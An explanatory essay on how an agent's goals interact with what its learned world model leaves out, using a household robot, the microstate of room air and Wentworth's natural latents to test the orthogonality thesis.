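# Goals About Things a Learned World Model Does Not Represent

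## What it means for a goal to refer to something a model leaves out

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. The usual picture of a capable agent has three parts: a world model that predicts how the environment will develop and respond to actions, an objective that scores the predicted outcomes, and a planner that searches for the actions with the best score. On this picture, a designer can replace the objective and the rest of the agent still works.

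The picture supports the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal can go together with almost any level of intelligence. But a planner can only score what its model contains, and a model learned from data leaves some things out. A goal may mention the exact arrangement of the molecules in a room, a category that nobody has ever used, or a force that the model can predict well without. What happens then depends on why the variable is missing and what it would take to add it.

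The example here is an imaginary household robot with wheels, a camera, a microphone and one arm. Its makers trained its world model on a year of recordings from ordinary homes. The model condenses what the robot has recently seen and done into 512 numbers.

### World model, planner and objective

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term "world model" for any learned representation that captures some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. In the robot, an encoder φ turns the history h of images and actions into the 512 numbers, z = φ(h). A second component predicts the next z from the current z and a proposed action. Given a goal, the planner simulates many action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted final z is closest to z_g, the encoding of the goal. The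 robot then carries out only the first action, observes again and replans, a method called model predictive control.

If the goal is to have the red mug on the table, the mug enters this calculation only through z_g. If the goal were to have the mug in the dustbin, z_g would be different, but the agent would use the same encoder, predictions and search. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, observes that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for agents of this design, because the builder could replace the utility function (the numerical score that the agent maximises) with any other.

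Many systems have no such separable parts, and Armstrong sets neural networks, evolved algorithms and humans aside as harder cases. They may still have a world model in a looser sense. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the behaviour of an agent that reliably reaches long sequences of goals determines an approximate model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for extracting that model. The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often and as its goals grow longer. The theorem guarantees nothing for goals only one step deep. It also assumes an agent that can already pursue a range of goals, so it does not cover goals that the agent cannot yet interpret.

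A critic might say that separating what an agent knows from what it wants was artificial from the start. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), classical decision theory assumes the two are independent, whereas an organism learns what it needs to survive, with pain and bitter tastes marking what matters. This account of how minds come about is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns which minds are possible. But if goals shape learning, a model that learned under one goal may lack the variables that another goal requires.

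### The weak and the strong thesis

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and by a final goal he means one that the agent pursues for its own sake. He added caveats that bear directly on missing variables. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these require memory. A goal may also count as the agent's own only if it is connected to the agent's decision processes, which requires processing power.

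Yudkowsky's later wiki article, *Orthogonality Thesis*, separates two forms of the thesis. In the weak form, for any tractable goal (one that feasible computation can serve), some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that its only difficulty is working out which actions would achieve the goal. Yudkowsky summarizes the condition as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals."

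In his test, aliens pay a person handsomely for every paperclip. The person would have no special trouble working out how to make paperclips, so an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake should have no special trouble either. No payment would help anyone force a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state to zero, so the thesis does not imply that an agent could pursue that goal effectively. It also does not imply that an agent could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. That goal fails because no state of the table satisfies it, not because the model lacks a variable, since a model can represent both evenness and oddness.

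The thesis also allows for designs that cannot take every goal. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only be functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily refit it to care about diamonds in its environment. The existence of one such design does not refute either form of the thesis. Likewise, the household robot may be unable to pursue a goal that some other robot pursues easily.

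### Why a finite model leaves things out

The most obvious reason a model leaves things out is that the agent is smaller than its environment. An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through every course of action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this with an agent that is part of the world it models. To model everything, that agent would have to model itself completely, and the self-model would be as big as the whole agent. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed's "big world hypothesis", which is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and can neither perceive the full state of the world nor represent the best action for every state. Bigger computers may not close the gap because, on this argument, the world grows more complex as the machines in it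 do.

The other reason is training, which excludes information well before a model runs out of room. The robot's model learned to predict, so its 512 numbers leave out whatever did not help prediction. In an extreme case Zhu describes, an encoder maps every situation to the same constant, which makes the next z perfectly predictable but gives the planner no information. Designers add training signals to prevent this collapse, for instance by requiring the model to reconstruct the camera image or predict rewards, and each signal affects what information the model keeps. Zhu calls a representation control sufficient if an agent that uses it can do as well as one with access to the whole history. This definition is relative to a decision problem with particular tasks and rewards, so an encoding that is sufficient for laying tables and sweeping floors may be useless for other tasks.

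### Latent variables, probes and fine-tuning

Most of what people want concerns things that no sensor registers directly. The robot's camera records brightness and colour, and the model has to infer that there is a mug, that the mug is full, and that someone is asleep next door. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. The forum essay *The Pointers Problem* observes that trees, rocks and cars are latent variables in a human's model of the world too, and that human values are mostly about such variables. It adds that people care about the true values of these variables, not only their own estimates. For example, a parent wants the child next door to be asleep, so a robot that only silenced the baby monitor would not have achieved the goal.

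A model may represent a latent variable without labeling it. To find out whether the robot's model represents how full the milk carton is, a researcher could stage 2,000 moments in the kitchen, weigh the carton at each, and record the 512 numbers that the model produces. She then fits a probe, a small model that is often just a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, to predict the weight, and tests it on moments she kept out of the fit. If the probe predicts well, the model represents the variable in the sense that matters here: a planner or a simple readout could use it. The robot may still not use it to choose actions. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the numbers may contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. A large, flexible probe may infer the variable itself, and so predict well even if the model doesn't represent it.

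Unlike a probe, fine-tuning changes the model. Engineers continue training it on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Zhu describes robot controllers, RT-2 and OpenVLA, that begin as networks trained on images and text and then learn from demonstrations labelled with the robot's actions. For the milk carton, training on a few thousand recordings labelled with the carton's weight might lead the model to encode fullness in its 512 numbers, where the planner can use it.

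### Five ways for a variable to be missing

Let G be the score that a goal assigns to a state of the world. The planner has access only to z, the model's representation of that state. If two states produce the same z but have different values of G, any objective written in terms of z gives them the same score, and the best score available is the average of G over all the states that share that z. A variable can be missing from z for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

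Suppose the householder wants an odd number of mugs on the shelf. The model tracks where each mug stands but has no variable for oddness. A few lines of code could compute it from what the model holds, by counting the mugs and checking the remainder. *The Pointers Problem* treats this as an ordinary condition for any agent with a large model. Such an agent works out parts of its model only as it needs them, and it can care about quantities it has never evaluated. Some variables take far longer to compute, though, and Armstrong excludes from the thesis any goal that takes the agent twenty years to check.

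Suppose the goal is to keep boiling water out of a mug that has a hairline crack. The crack is visible in the camera image, but the encoder drops it because its dozen pixels hardly affect any prediction of how the kitchen will look. Zhu warns that a learned representation may keep features that are easy to predict and lose those that planning needs. In principle, this loss is simple to diagnose, because a probe could find the crack in the raw images but not in the encoder's output z.

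Now suppose the goal is to keep the radon in the cellar low. Radon is a colourless, odourless gas that none of the robot's sensors can detect, so its level is not recorded in the data. The robot could guess a little from correlations, such as whether the cellar window has been shut all winter, but it could not do better by thinking harder about the same recordings. *The Pointers Problem* gives a similar example, in which even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video. More recordings of the same kind would not help the robot, because it needs a different kind of observation.

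A variable can be too fine or too unstable to track. Suppose a householder wants every speck of dust in the living-room air back where it floated at noon. A good enough camera might have recorded the specks, and storing their positions would be feasible, since a million specks need three million numbers, far more than 512 but easily handled by a modern computer. Keeping those numbers correct would be hard, because every draught moves the specks, small errors in the estimated air currents soon become large errors in position, and the robot's own arm stirs the air as it reaches out.

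The last goal is to stop the luck from running out of the horseshoe over the front door. The people in the house may have a rich and consistent idea of this luck, with rules about which way up the horseshoe should hang. The horseshoe and their beliefs exist, but the luck does not, so the variable has no counterpart in the world. *The Pointers Problem* gives the perpetual motion machine as another example of a clear concept with no real referent. The robot can learn to keep the horseshoe the right way up, or to keep the family content about it, but either is a substitute goal, and someone has to decide that it is acceptable.

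The classification depends on the agent as well as the goal. If the robot that could not pursue low radon had a radon detector, its observations would include the reading, and we would next need to check whether the encoder keeps it.

### What a missing variable costs

We compare the following cases by the data, computation, memory and time they require. Data means the observations and labels a model needs to learn the variable. Computation includes both training and evaluating the variable in use. Memory is the space needed to store the variable and the goal. Time is how long the agent must wait to get the variable, or how long a value remains usable once the agent has it. Time is separate from computation because extra processors can speed up a calculation but can't shorten the wait for a winter's worth of radon readings.

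Computing a variable during planning can take longer than it seems, because a planner evaluates its objective many times. If the robot compares 1,000 candidate plans of ten steps each and scores every step, it evaluates the objective 10,000 times for each decision. A calculation that takes a thousandth of a second then adds ten seconds to every movement of the arm, if the robot does the evaluations one after another.

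| Goal | Why the variable is missing | What would supply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd number of mugs on the shelf | Computable, but not stored | A short calculation on each predicted state | Computation |
| No boiling water in the cracked mug | Observed, but discarded | Labelled images and fine-tuning of the encoder | Data |
| Low radon in the cellar | Absent from the data | A detector, and readings over many months | Data and time |
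| Dust back where it was at noon | Too fine and too unstable | Constant remeasurement, faster than the air moves | Time, then memory |
| Luck kept in the horseshoe | No counterpart in the world | Nothing; only a substitute goal is possible | None of the four helps |

An agent may also change its goal to save resources. Bostrom notes that if part of a utility function takes a lot of resources to store or process and will rarely make a difference, the agent has a practical reason to discard that part.

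### What is at stake for the orthogonality thesis

A missing variable might refute the thesis, limit the goals it covers, or only make some of those goals harder to pursue. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the strongest of these conclusions. It claims that the thesis fails because an agent's internal goals cannot go beyond the language of its own world model. For example, a worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat and cold, but it cannot have the goal of getting a job because it has no concept of one. The post argues that greater intelligence only postpones the problem, because an agent inside its world must always compress that world, and some concepts will be too large to fit.

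The objection is weaker than that. Bostrom had already allowed for the worm, and Armstrong defends the thesis only for goals "of feasible complexity", which excludes a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. Neither case involves a highly intelligent agent that could serve a goal for pay but not for its own sake. A commenter under the post similarly replies that a concept's complexity should count as part of the goal's tractability.

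That reply needs a limit, because if all the work of supplying a variable counts as part of the goal's own difficulty, no observation could count against the strong form. Yudkowsky wants the thesis to be true in practice and not by definition, and he counts only the search for actions that achieve the goal. Learning a new concept is hard to classify under this rule, because it is not quite a search for actions, but often no such search can start without it.

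*The Obliqueness Thesis*, another critical post, reads the strong form as a claim about program length: the shortest program for an agent with a given intelligence and goal is about as long as the program for the intelligence plus the specification of the goal. A goal about the red mug adds only a line or two to the robot's program, because its model already represents mugs. A goal about radon must also define radon, because the model doesn't represent it. The post argues that goals which reuse parts of an agent's architecture give programs shorter than the sum, and treats this as evidence against the strong form. Taken literally, though, Yudkowsky's wording rules out only extra difficulty, and shorter programs for some goals don't make other goals more difficult. Program length also ignores data and running time, so a goal that takes one line to write may need an impractical amount of either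 to pursue. *Orthogonality is expensive* makes a further complaint, that keeping an agent open to every goal takes a lot of resources.

The aliens' test gives a cleaner comparison. Suppose one robot wants money and the householder pays it to keep radon low, while another wants low radon for its own sake. Both need the detector and the months of readings, so the task is equally demanding for both, and the strong form survives. The difference is that the hired robot has a working objective from the first day, which gives it a reason to learn what radon is. The other robot's planner has nothing to score until its model represents radon, so someone else must first get the concept into the model, or must state the goal indirectly, as low levels of whatever the word "radon" refers to. The indirect goal works only if the model already represents words and what they refer to.

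## The exact arrangement of the molecules in a room

A householder who wants low radon can at least buy a detector. Suppose the householder instead wants the air in the living room to be in one particular microstate at noon, meaning that every molecule has a specified position, velocity and rotation. The goal is definite, since a physicist could say what would count as success. The room holds 50 cubic metres of air at 25 °C and normal pressure, and the robot's model represents that air, if at all, by a temperature and perhaps a draught.

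### The memory the goal needs

Entropy measures how many microstates share a macrostate, a coarse description such as a temperature, a pressure and a volume. Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of microstates and k is a constant. Specifying one of the W microstates takes log₂ W bits, which equals S / (k ln 2).

For nitrogen at 25 °C, the standard molar entropy is about 192 joules per mole per kelvin. Dividing by the gas constant (8.314, which is Boltzmann's constant times the number of molecules in a mole) gives 23.1 per molecule, and dividing that by ln 2 gives about 33 bits. Roughly 26 bits specify the molecule's position and motion through space, and the other 7 specify its rotation. The number is finite because quantum mechanics sets a smallest meaningful cell of position and momentum. Air is about a fifth oxygen, which adds about one more bit per molecule.

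A mole of gas at this temperature fills 24.5 litres, so the room contains about 2,040 moles, or 1.2 × 10²⁷ molecules. In *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics*, Givental (2026) calculates an average spacing of 3.3 nanometres between air molecules, which gives nearly the same count. At 33 bits per molecule, it takes about 4 × 10²⁸ bits to write down one microstate of the room.

If a memory could hold one bit in every atom, which no present chip comes close to doing, the description would fill about 0.8 cubic metres of silicon, or nearly two tonnes of memory for 60 kilograms of air. The agent would need about as much again for its estimate of the air's present state. This is far too much for a household robot, but far less than the five planets' worth of material in the goal that Armstrong excluded as too complex. Memory alone therefore doesn't put this goal out of reach for every possible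 agent.

Some microstates, such as the one with the lowest possible energy, have much shorter descriptions, but they are very rare. Each description picks out at most one microstate, and there are so few short descriptions that fewer than one microstate in a thousand has one even eleven bits shorter than the full length. A target chosen at random will almost certainly need all 4 × 10²⁸ bits.

### How long a prediction lasts

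Even when the target is written down, the planner has to predict where the molecules will go. Givental treats them as hard balls about 0.3 nanometres across that move at about 500 metres a second. Each ball sweeps out a thin tube and hits the other molecules in it, about 5 billion of them a second. Between collisions a molecule flies about 100 nanometres, some 300 times its diameter.

If the point where two molecules touch is uncertain by a tiny distance δ, the angle at which they bounce apart is uncertain by about δ divided by a molecule's diameter. After a flight of 300 diameters, the next point of contact is uncertain by about 300δ. Each collision multiplies the error by a factor A, so after n collisions it is δ × Aⁿ. Givental uses a cautious A of 10, because flights vary in length and some collisions shrink the error.

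He starts from an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the Planck length, below which physicists doubt that distance means anything. After 25 collisions the error is the size of a molecule, and the molecule hits a different neighbour from the one predicted. After 35 collisions the error is about a metre. At 5 billion collisions a second, 35 collisions take less than 10⁻⁸ seconds.

The estimate is rough, but that hardly matters because the time depends on the logarithm of the starting error. Each further decimal digit of precision in the initial measurement keeps the prediction good for one more collision, so a measurement a billion times more precise would add nine collisions, or about two billionths of a second. Forecasting a single second would require 5 billion digits for every coordinate of every molecule. By the entropy calculation, about ten digits specify everything about a molecule, and any further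 digits have no physical meaning.

Outside influences set a similar limit. In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel noted that moving one gram of matter by one centimetre, far outside the solar system, would change the pull of gravity on Earth enough to send gas molecules along completely different paths within a second. (The change takes years to arrive, but a movement years ago disturbs the air today just as well.) The physicist Michael Berry worked out a more extreme case in 1978, and Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, repeats the calculation for a butterfly on a planet in the Andromeda galaxy:

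1. A wing of mass m that moves by Δr at a distance r changes the acceleration of an air molecule here by Δa = 2GmΔr/r³, where G is the gravitational constant.
2. Over the time τ between two collisions, this shifts the molecule by about τ²Δa, which alters the angle of its next bounce by Δθ₁ ≈ τ²Δa/R, where R is the molecule's radius.
3. Each collision multiplies the change by l/R, the length of a free flight over the radius, which is about 1,000.

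For a 10-milligram wing that flaps through one centimetre at a distance of 10²² metres, Δθ₁ is about 10⁻⁹⁰. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 1,000, so after 30 collisions it reaches 1 and the molecule's direction is completely uncertain. The same formula gives about 24 collisions for Borel's gram if it is four light years away. For a single electron at the edge of the visible universe, Palmer gives about 50 collisions, and a web note by Hammett, citing a textbook exercise by the astrophysicist T. Padmanabhan, gives about 60.

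One objection is that a distant mass pulls every molecule in the room almost equally, and an equal pull does not change which molecules collide. Only the difference in pull between neighbouring molecules matters. That difference is smaller than the pull itself by the ratio of their separation to the distance of the mass, about 10⁻²⁹ for Andromeda. This correction raises the number of collisions the butterfly needs from about 30 to about 40. The same problem affects larger objects. According to Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*, Berry found that after six or seven collisions the path of a billiard ball depends on the gravity of the people standing round the table.

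Quantum mechanics shortens the forecast further. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty alone makes it impossible to predict which molecule a given one will hit next. For air and water, the answer was less than one. Givental uses the formula √(ħt/2m) for the smallest possible spread of a moving object, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, t the time of flight and m the mass. For a nitrogen molecule between two collisions, it gives about 0.5 nanometres, which is wider than the molecule and leads to the same conclusion. Physics World reported the pair's broader claim that all practically useful probabilities come from quantum physics, but the goal about the room depends only on the result for air.

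A better computer would not make the forecast possible, because the computer's own electrons also pull on the air. Palmer points out that an exact calculation would have to include a model of the computer doing it. This is the problem of an agent that must model itself, and it arises even when the agent only has to predict a room.

The statistics of the room remain stable. Hammett remarks that butterflies can change which days are rainy in New York but cannot make it snow there in July. Schwartz (2021) makes a similar point in *Lecture 3* about a gas in equilibrium, whose molecules keep moving while its pressure, temperature and probability distribution over microstates stay constant. Many different learners could be expected to arrive at temperature as a summary of the gas, and a robot whose goal is a room at 21 °C at noon needs only a thermometer and a heater.

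### The hash of the universe

Yudkowsky's example of an intractable goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's digitized quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns a file of practically any length into a string of 512 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and for an ordinary file, a computer can calculate it in a fraction of a second. But changing one bit of the file flips about half of the 512 bits, in a pattern nobody knows how to predict without running the procedure.

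An answer is therefore easy to check but hard to find. No known method of finding a file whose hash is all zeros is much better than trying files until one works, which would take about 2⁵¹² attempts, a number with 155 digits. Most searches go faster because a partial success helps to find a full one. An engineer training a neural network, for example, can calculate which small changes will reduce its errors. But changing a file slightly produces an unrelated hash, so a file whose hash has 300 zeros is no nearer to a solution than one whose hash has 250.

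A smaller version of this goal is practical. Bitcoin miners earn money by searching for data whose hash, from a related hash function, begins with enough zeros. Yudkowsky's version is hopeless partly because it requires so many zeros and partly because of its input. No agent can read out the quantum state of the universe, and its own computer is part of that state, so running the calculation changes the input. If the hash behaves like a random number, about one moment in 2⁵¹² will have a hash of zero whatever anyone does.

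The air in the living room differs from the hash in two ways. The recipe for the target is long, while the hash's is short, and the agent can define partial success, for example as the share of molecules in the right place. But the agent still can't use this measure to choose what to do, because the laws of motion scramble the air much as the hash function scrambles a file. If the robot moves its arm slightly to the left at one minute to noon, practically every molecule will be somewhere else at noon, with no useful relation between the size of the movement and the result.

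A larger target does not necessarily make the goal achievable. Suppose the householder would accept any microstate of the air whose hash is zero. About one arrangement in 2⁵¹² would qualify, so there would be astronomically many acceptable arrangements instead of one, but the robot would still have no way of steering towards any of them.

### What an ideal agent would do

Suppose an outcome scores 1 if the air is in the target microstate s* at noon and 0 otherwise. The expected score of an action a is then P(s* | a), the probability of the target given that action, and an ideal agent picks an action that maximizes it.

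The agent can improve its chance of reaching the target by matching the target's number of molecules and total energy, so it should seal the windows and bring the room to the right temperature. The target is impossible in a room that is much too cold. Once the room has the right macrostate, all the microstates are about equally likely, and the chance of the target is about one in 2 to the power 4 × 10²⁸. An agent that cares about nothing else would still make these preparations, because even that chance is better than none. After that, stirring the air, waiting and going to sleep all give the same probability, so the agent would be indifferent between them even if it were a hundred times more intelligent.

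So the robot's failure to produce the microstate is not evidence that it is stupid or that the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is false. In the aliens' test, an agent paid to produce the microstate would also seal the windows, set the thermostat and then do nothing more. The two agents do equally well, but comparing them shows almost nothing. An observer couldn't tell either of them from an agent that simply likes a closed room at 25 °C, so anyone who thinks that having a goal consists in behaving accordingly may doubt that the robot or the paid agent has the microstate goal at all.

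Indifference also depends on the actions available. An agent that gives up when it could have found a way to raise its odds of success lacks something. The obvious approach is to change the system until its state becomes easy to track.

Cooling is one way, because entropy falls with temperature, and a perfect crystal close enough to absolute zero has practically only one microstate, the one with the lowest energy. If that microstate were the householder's target, the agent could approach it by tracking a single number, the temperature, without storing a list of positions. This would be extremely difficult, since 60 kilograms of frozen air would have to be colder than a millionth of a degree above absolute zero. But the goal would have a gradient, so more skill and better equipment would bring the agent closer.

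An exact and arbitrary arrangement can also be kept in computer storage. Ordinary computers keep a particular sequence of 8 billion bits intact for years because each bit corresponds to a coarse property of many electrons or atoms, such as the charge on a tiny piece of the chip, which the jostling of single particles almost never changes. Given enough material, an agent could write the 4 × 10²⁸ bits of the target into such a memory and keep them correct. So the goal about the air fails because the air is unstable, not because the target is too detailed or arbitrary.

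If the householder asked for a microstate of warm gas, neither method produces it. Frozen air is in a different state, and a record only describes the target. The agent could try to assemble the gas itself, but it would have to release 10²⁷ molecules at the right places and speeds within the last billionth of a second or so before noon. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on why the householder wanted the arrangement. A record might do if the purpose was to preserve it.

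### Whether utility has to be about particles

Most people want things like warm rooms, not particular microstates. But a room consists of particles, so one might think that a complete statement of any goal must assign a score to each arrangement of them. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) writes that, leaving quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined final goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But he points out that physics may have no well-defined end of time, and that an arrangement reached earlier would usually not last. A function that measured "goodness" would also have to assign a value to more than a googolplex of possible arrangements. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, while the number of microstates of a room has about 10²⁸ digits.) Most of those arrangements contain no stars, planets or people,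 so human preferences give little guidance on how good they are.

A scoring function does not have to list every arrangement of particles, so the number of arrangements is a weaker objection than it looks. The short rule "one point for each mug on the shelf" assigns a value to every arrangement, including those with no shelf. Tegmark's stronger objection is that a goal may become undefined as an AI comes to understand the world better. He thinks the only goals we can now program that are guaranteed to stay well defined are purely physical ones, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, and he sees no reason to expect that any of these would be good for people.

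However, a goal can be completely well defined in physical terms and still give an agent nothing to do, as with the living-room air. Of the goals on Tegmark's list, entropy and energy are coarse quantities that an agent could track and influence, but an agent usually could not do the same for an exact arrangement of particles.

The theorists Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy disagreed about how to avoid goals at the level of particles. Both take it that an agent embedded in its world should not have to start out knowing microscopic physics. Demski's remedy is to give up the idea that utility is a function of complete descriptions of the world. He favours a framework named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns values directly to events, such as "the mug is on the table". If an event A splits into two cases B and C, the values have to satisfy

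V(A) = [P(B)V(B) + P(C)V(C)] / [P(B) + P(C)].

Suppose a mug on the table is worth 10 if it is full and 2 if it is empty, and it is full one time in four. Then "the mug is on the table" is worth 4. The agent can divide cases as finely as it likes, but it never has to reach a bottom level that specifies everything.

Kosoy replied that an agent can still have an ordinary utility function, as long as it is defined in the terms in which the goal was stated. A goal about people, for example, comes with some model of what a person is. Learning microscopic physics helps the agent predict in more detail how people and objects behave, but does not change the definition of the goal. On this view, the robot's goal of 21 °C is about temperature, and anything it may later learn about molecules only helps it heat the room.

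Demski had two doubts about this. The first was that an agent with a macroscopic goal and no probabilities at all for what happens at the microscopic level might be too cautious to do much, since for all it knows any unusual experiment could destroy the world. Kosoy answered that the agent's beliefs include many detailed hypotheses about the microscopic world, so it isn't completely ignorant. Demski's second doubt was that people don't stick to one set of terms. They may think about the same situation as economists, with individuals who each maximise their own pleasure, and also as hippies, with good and bad energy between people, and combining the two may take open-ended philosophical work. Kosoy thought this conflated two questions. A theory of ideal agents need not reconcile the two views, and an AI that serves people can learn how their preferences change the way it learns other facts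 about them.

They also disagreed about how strange a utility function should be allowed to be. Demski wanted to allow goals that depend on an endless future, such as having a button pressed at some point. Kosoy objected that agents with such goals may have no best course of action. If pressing the button gives slightly more utility with each day of delay, and never pressing it gives none, then whichever day the agent picks, the next would have been better. Demski accepted this and proposed aiming to limit the agent's loss instead of finding a perfect policy.

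Neither proposal requires an agent to score microstates or makes the householder's original request any easier. Kosoy's scheme would need the goal to be stated in terms of molecules from the start, and Demski's would need the agent to assign a value to the event that the air is in s*. Either agent could do this with enough memory, but once the windows were shut and the room was at 25 °C, its planner would still assign every action the same value.

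## Temperature and the concepts most learners are expected to share

Almost any learner that models the living-room air well will come to use its temperature as a variable, whatever the learner's goals are, even though temperature carries almost no information about any single molecule. The same is not true of the air's exact microstate.

Nate Soares, who worked on this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why with the example of predicting the velocity of one numbered particle in a box of gas after a long time. Better measurements and more computing power improve the prediction only until it reaches the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, a bell curve for each direction of motion whose width depends on the average energy per particle, and therefore on the temperature. Beyond that point Soares describes a barren plateau, where a superintelligence does no better than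 a physics student until it can simulate every collision exactly, which no agent in the room could do.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The researcher John Wentworth proposed that many everyday concepts resemble temperature in this respect. His natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts, which *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* sets out separately:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds the information that is relevant far away. To predict the speed of a sled, a physicist needs a few numbers about the hill and the snow and can ignore the individual snowflakes.
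- Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the ones that people use in everyday thought and language.

The post treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a mathematical one. Any of the three could fail while the others hold. For example, the world might allow compact summaries, but different learners might choose different ones, or machines might agree on summaries that no human language has a word for.

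In a long and partly critical review of this work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner illustrate the case for convergence with a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, and so would an animal with quite different aims. The mouse does not need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise washes out those effects before they reach it.

Their review also points out that the hypothesis needs the set of useful concepts to be roughly discrete. A spinning gear has a rotational speed ω and a temperature T, but a learner could instead track a mixture such as ω^α × T^β, for any numbers α and β. If all these mixtures were equally useful, two learners would have no reason to settle on the same one. The set must therefore include rotational speed and temperature but exclude the mixtures.

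### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalized the idea of a shared concept in *Natural Latents*. Let X₁ be the state of the molecules in one corner of the living room, X₂ the state of those in the opposite corner, and Λ a latent variable, here the temperature. Λ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂ if it satisfies two conditions.

The mediation condition requires the two corners to be independent once the value of Λ is fixed:

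P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

A complete description of one corner is no more useful than the temperature for predicting the other corner, because the collisions have erased every other connection between them.

The redundancy condition requires each corner alone to determine Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For air this holds almost exactly. The energy of N molecules determines the temperature with a relative error of about √(2/(3N)), and a cubic millimetre of the living-room air contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ molecules. A perfect measurement of that cubic millimetre would give the temperature of the room to within two millionths of a degree.

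Real systems satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. An unseen flip of a fair coin has an uncertainty of one bit. The redundancy error is the largest value, across the parts Xⱼ, of H(Λ | Xⱼ), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing that part. The mediation error measures how far the true probabilities are from the product in the formula above.

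A variable can satisfy either condition without the other. The complete microstate of one corner, X₁, is trivially a mediator, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn more about it from X₂. But it is not redundant, because the other corner doesn't reveal it. Whether the room is warmer than 20 °C is redundant, because either corner shows it, but it is not a mediator, because among warm rooms a hotter left corner still goes with a hotter right corner.

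### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central result of *Natural Latents* is that every mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose Λ is a mediator and R is some redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For the exact case, the argument takes four steps:

1. Fix one value of Λ. The parts X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well.
2. Those two quantities are also always equal, because each of them is R.
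3. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies. If R could still be "warm" or "cool" with equal probability, two independent corners would disagree half the time.
4. So R has a single value for each value of Λ, which means that R is a function of Λ.

Intuitively, anything that both parts reveal is information they share, and the mediator must carry all shared information. The result also holds approximately. If the mediation error is ε_med and the redundancy error is ε_red, at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about R remain once Λ is known.

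A natural latent is therefore the smallest possible mediator, since every other mediator contains all its information, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. So two natural latents over the same parts must determine each other. For example, if one physicist thinks in degrees Celsius and another in average energy per molecule, each can convert the other's numbers.

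### When one agent's concept translates into another's

The theorem about translation concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. It rests on these assumptions:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observables X₁ and X₂.
- They divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
- Alice's latent variables account for every connection between X₁ and X₂, and so do Bob's. In other words, both sets are mediators.

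Alice's and Bob's latent variables may otherwise have nothing in common. Under these conditions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of whichever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂.

The "if" half follows from the previous result, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell observe that Bob could choose a very detailed latent, such as X₁ itself or X₂ itself, since each is trivially a mediator. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

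For the living room, the theorem means that the temperature is a function of Bob's description of the air, as long as that description accounts for everything the two corners have in common. This holds even if Bob has never heard of temperature and describes the air by the complete microstate of one corner, or by 40 numbers that no physicist would recognize.

### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Wentworth and Lorell use a biased coin to check how large the errors are. Carol doesn't know the bias and starts out considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is in effect the side that came up more often. She then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The bias is Λ, the median of the first batch is R, and the two batches are X₁ and X₂.

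The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is exactly zero. The median is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median as the first. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These coins make up about 6 per cent of the possibilities, and for them the uncertainty is almost a full bit.

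The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A more careful version of the proof reduces the bound to 0.058 bits. The true figure, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is loose but roughly the right size.

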